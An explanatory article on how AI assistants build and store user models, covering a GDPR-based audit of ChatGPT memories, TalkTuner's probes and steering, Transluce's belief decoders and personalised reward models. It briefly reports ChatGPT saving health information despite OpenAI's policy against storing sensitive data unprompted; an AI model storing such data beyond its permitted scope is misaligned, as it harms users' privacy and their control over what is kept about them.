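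Users can easily miss a step when removing a fact from an assistant's memory. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the memories that came from it, and deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory. Google warns that a fact may remain in an old chat if the user only disconnects an app, or in the app if the user only deletes the chats.

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their designs in opposite directions. Claude's older memory rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, while ChatGPT's kept a list of individual memories, which some users can still choose. A list is easier to check and correct one entry at a time. A summary that updates itself can drop outdated facts without any effort from the user, but it can also change wording the user had approved. Claude's older summary also dropped information from deleted chats, but its new topics do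 not.

### An audit of 2,050 memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, who requested their data under the GDPR and donated it to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT appears to have saved the other 96% unprompted. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", but they may have missed some requests because the phrases they list are English and more than half of the participants lived in continental Europe. Even so, few participants had deliberately written much of their own user model.

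To check the memories, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each one with the person's conversations and earlier memories:

| Support for the memory | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

At these rates, each person with memories would have about three that were weakly supported or worse. Some of those may have been correct, because GPT-4o did not see the files people had uploaded. Others were overinterpretations. After one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, but Ruth asked for films like *Hereditary*, and the same inference about her would be false.

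The paper also reports that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what people had written. This figure is limited evidence of grounding because it measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the comparison text. It was 47% when that text was the latest message alone, and rose to 84% only when the text also included the earlier conversation and past memories. A longer text will contain more of the same words by chance, and including old memories means that one wrong memory can appear to support the next.

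Nobody asked the participants whether the memories were true. A memory can match a conversation and still be wrong about the person, who may have been asking on a friend's behalf, writing fiction or describing a plan they later dropped. The audit also could not show whether ChatGPT had failed to save things people wanted it to remember. It covered only individual saved memories, so its error rates may not apply to the newer summary.

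GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as describing a mental state, such as a wish, a belief or an emotion, and 7% as containing the kinds of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked for it. These figures are estimates, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories.

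Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent unwanted memories from forming. They trained models to rephrase a message before the person sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rephrased messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the person. Ruth could do something similar by mentioning that the films were for her housemate.

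### A dashboard for hidden guesses

Language models also infer things about people without saving the inferences. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a system that displays some of these inferences and lets people change them. It works with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, and covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

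The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known attribute, such as being an older adult. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the network's internal numbers at that point. They then trained a probe, like the ones developers use on recommender embeddings, to predict the attribute from those numbers.

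For changing the guesses, they trained a second set of probes on the numbers at the end of the user's last message, when the network is about to answer a real request. Each of these control probes gives a direction v. While the model writes its answer, TalkTuner repeatedly shifts the internal numbers x in ten of the network's layers:

new x = x + 8v

To test this, the researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each, for example one with the gender shifted towards male and one towards female. They counted an adjustment as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer was which.

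| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probe: successful adjustments | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probe: successful adjustments | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at detecting the attributes, but the control probes were better at changing the answers. The success rates are high, though random guessing would score 50%. The test did not measure whether an adjustment also changed things it should have left alone. A shift towards low socioeconomic status clearly did, since the model went from suggesting both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii to saying there were no direct flights.

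Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its predictions of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' accuracy on artificial conversations. Always predicting "college-educated adult woman" would have done better, at about 86%, because all the participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. This assumes that none of them was over 64. Averaged over all turns, TalkTuner's predictions were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

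Participants still wanted the dashboard, rating their wish to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Five said it was uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One argued that if the model was always going to make such guesses, people were better off being able to see and correct them.

Using the controls, nearly half of the participants also found biases that a saved list would not have shown. When one man set his status to low, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another, a woman who also got better answers that way, said she was sad that the settings that produced them did not match her profile. The group was small and highly educated, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common such experiences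 would be among the public.

### Wrong about the person, right about the model

One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The dashboard had correctly shown the model's mistaken assumption. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, although they had trained the dashboard's probes to predict users' true attributes, not the model's assumptions.

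Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, made this distinction central to *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They measure a model's "revealed belief" by asking questions whose answers depend on an assumption about the user. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the person lives in Japan.

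They then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that takes the original model's internal numbers as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An overseer can ask it, "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Chen and colleagues needed a separate probe for each category, but the decoder could often answer questions about attributes missing from its training data.

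On real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified people's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on people's true gender. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with only 26% or 6% for direct questions, depending on their form. One possible reason is that the larger model more often declines to guess. Asking an assistant what it believes about a user is therefore not a reliable way to check its hidden user model.

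Revealed beliefs are hard to measure too. When the researchers asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. For the smaller model, two other requests worked better, a Wikipedia-style fact box and an obituary, and the researchers kept only the conversations where both implied the same gender. The 73% figure therefore excludes the conversations in which the model's assumption was least stable.

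Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to change the model's assumptions, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until the decoder's output changed. This worked for most attributes when the decoder had access to every layer of the network. With access to only one middle layer, the decoder detected the assumptions about equally well, but adjusting them had much less effect on the model's replies. A dashboard built on the second version could therefore show Ruth that her correction had worked while the assistant went on as before. The crime-fan classifier in UPR failed in the same way.

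As a further check, the researchers found small groups of neurons that influenced whether the model placed a user in France, India or South Korea. When they strengthened the French group, both the model's replies and the decoder's answers shifted towards France, even though the decoder had not been trained on such changes. This makes it more likely that the decoder reads information the model uses.

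A follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), gives the decoder a bottleneck by making it answer from a short list of concepts extracted from the network's activity. An overseer can then inspect the list as well as the answer.

### Written summaries and learned vectors

Developers can also personalise the reward model, which scores possible replies during training according to how much people would like them. A standard reward model gives a reply A the score r(A) and predicts that people will prefer it to B with probability

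σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ turns any number into a probability. Everyone shares the same scores, so if half of users want short answers and half want long ones, the best it can do is predict 50% for each.

A personalised reward model adds a description of the user, z:

σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

If Ruth likes short answers, the model might score the short reply 2 and the long one 0, which gives an 88% probability that she will prefer the short one. For someone with the opposite taste, the same model could predict a 12% probability of preferring the short reply.

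*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents z as a vector. An encoder network estimates the vector, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from a few pairs of replies that the user has compared. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's other choices and penalises vectors that are too far from a standard distribution. The method was 10–25% more accurate than earlier methods that did not model individual users. To correct such a vector, Ruth would have to change or add comparisons, much as she had to change ratings in matrix factorisation.

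*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) represents each user with a written summary, z. Its method, PLUS, trains a language model to write summaries that help a reward model predict people's choices. The reward for a summary is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the reply the user chose. If "prefers short answers" raises that probability from 50% to 88%, the summary's reward rises from −0.69 to −0.13. Training alternates between the summary writer and the reward model, so each adapts to the other.

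With new users and new topics, PLUS was 25% more accurate than the best competing personalised reward model. This is good evidence that a readable user model can be at least as accurate as a vector. When the topic changed, the reward model also did better with the summary than with the person's whole history, probably because a short description is easier to learn from. Training the summariser mattered too, since summaries from models not trained for the task, even GPT-4, often missed important details.

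However, several of the tests favoured text. In one, half of the simulated users in the training data liked to talk about dogs and half about cats, while the new users preferred rabbits or birds. A language model can already interpret "prefers rabbits", whereas a vector trained only on dog and cat lovers may have no way to express it. PLUS also used data from about 1,000 real people, whose tastes are harder to put into a phrase. On that data, GPT-4o's replies with PLUS summaries won 72% of comparisons against its unpersonalised replies. This shows that a summary can work in a model that was not trained with it, which a vector normally can't, but not how a vector would have done on the same data.

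Nam and colleagues add that short summaries are easier to review and edit. That is plausible, but training the writer and reader together can cause leakage.

Vectors have other advantages. Because Poddar and colleagues' encoder estimates its own uncertainty, the system can choose the comparisons that would reveal the most about a new user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which presents a later vector method, argues that vectors suit preferences that are hard to summarise, for example in systems that generate images or control machines. Someone might be able to pick the better of two pictures without being able to say why.

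A readable model can also be learned by watching what people do. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes GUM, which turns screenshots and other observations into plain statements, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While one of the researchers was writing the paper, GUM produced the statement that they were working on its section about general user models, with a confidence of 0.8. GUM's statements can be about anything, so it isn't limited by a fixed vocabulary as Grundy was. The confidence scores could show Ruth which statements to check first. But GUM learns entirely from observation, so if her housemate borrowed her laptop, it could make the same mistake as the film service.

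### Whether a corrected memory stays corrected

A correction to an assistant's user model may not last, and it may not take effect right away. OpenAI says that information from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what is useful to remember. If someone turns memory off and back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Google says that when people delete or update data in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect the change. The companies' help pages don't state how often corrections last.

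Some corrections may not register. In *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports typing into the update field and seeing no change in the summary. This is one person's experience, but it shows why having a text box doesn't prove that users can control the summary.

Even a correction that stays in memory may not affect the replies. To build their training data, Choi and colleagues gave models a statement about the user, much as an assistant supplies a saved memory, and then a question whose answer should depend on it. They kept only the examples in which the reply clearly reflected the stated attribute, which were 20% of the examples for the smaller Llama model and 26% for the larger one. These figures don't measure how often memory fails, because many of the rejected examples may have had vague statements or questions that did not need the information.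 But they roughly suggest that a model can receive a fact about someone and still not use it in its answer.

A proper test would give an assistant a false impression through ordinary conversation and then correct it using the company's controls. Researchers would check the replies after a day, a week and a month, and compare them with those from accounts that never had the false memory. In some accounts, they would also repeat the kind of request that caused the error. They would test the assistant with ordinary requests as well as asking what it remembers, because its answer may not match what it assumes in practice. In Ruth's case, they would ask what she should watch tonight and count how many horror films the assistant recommends.
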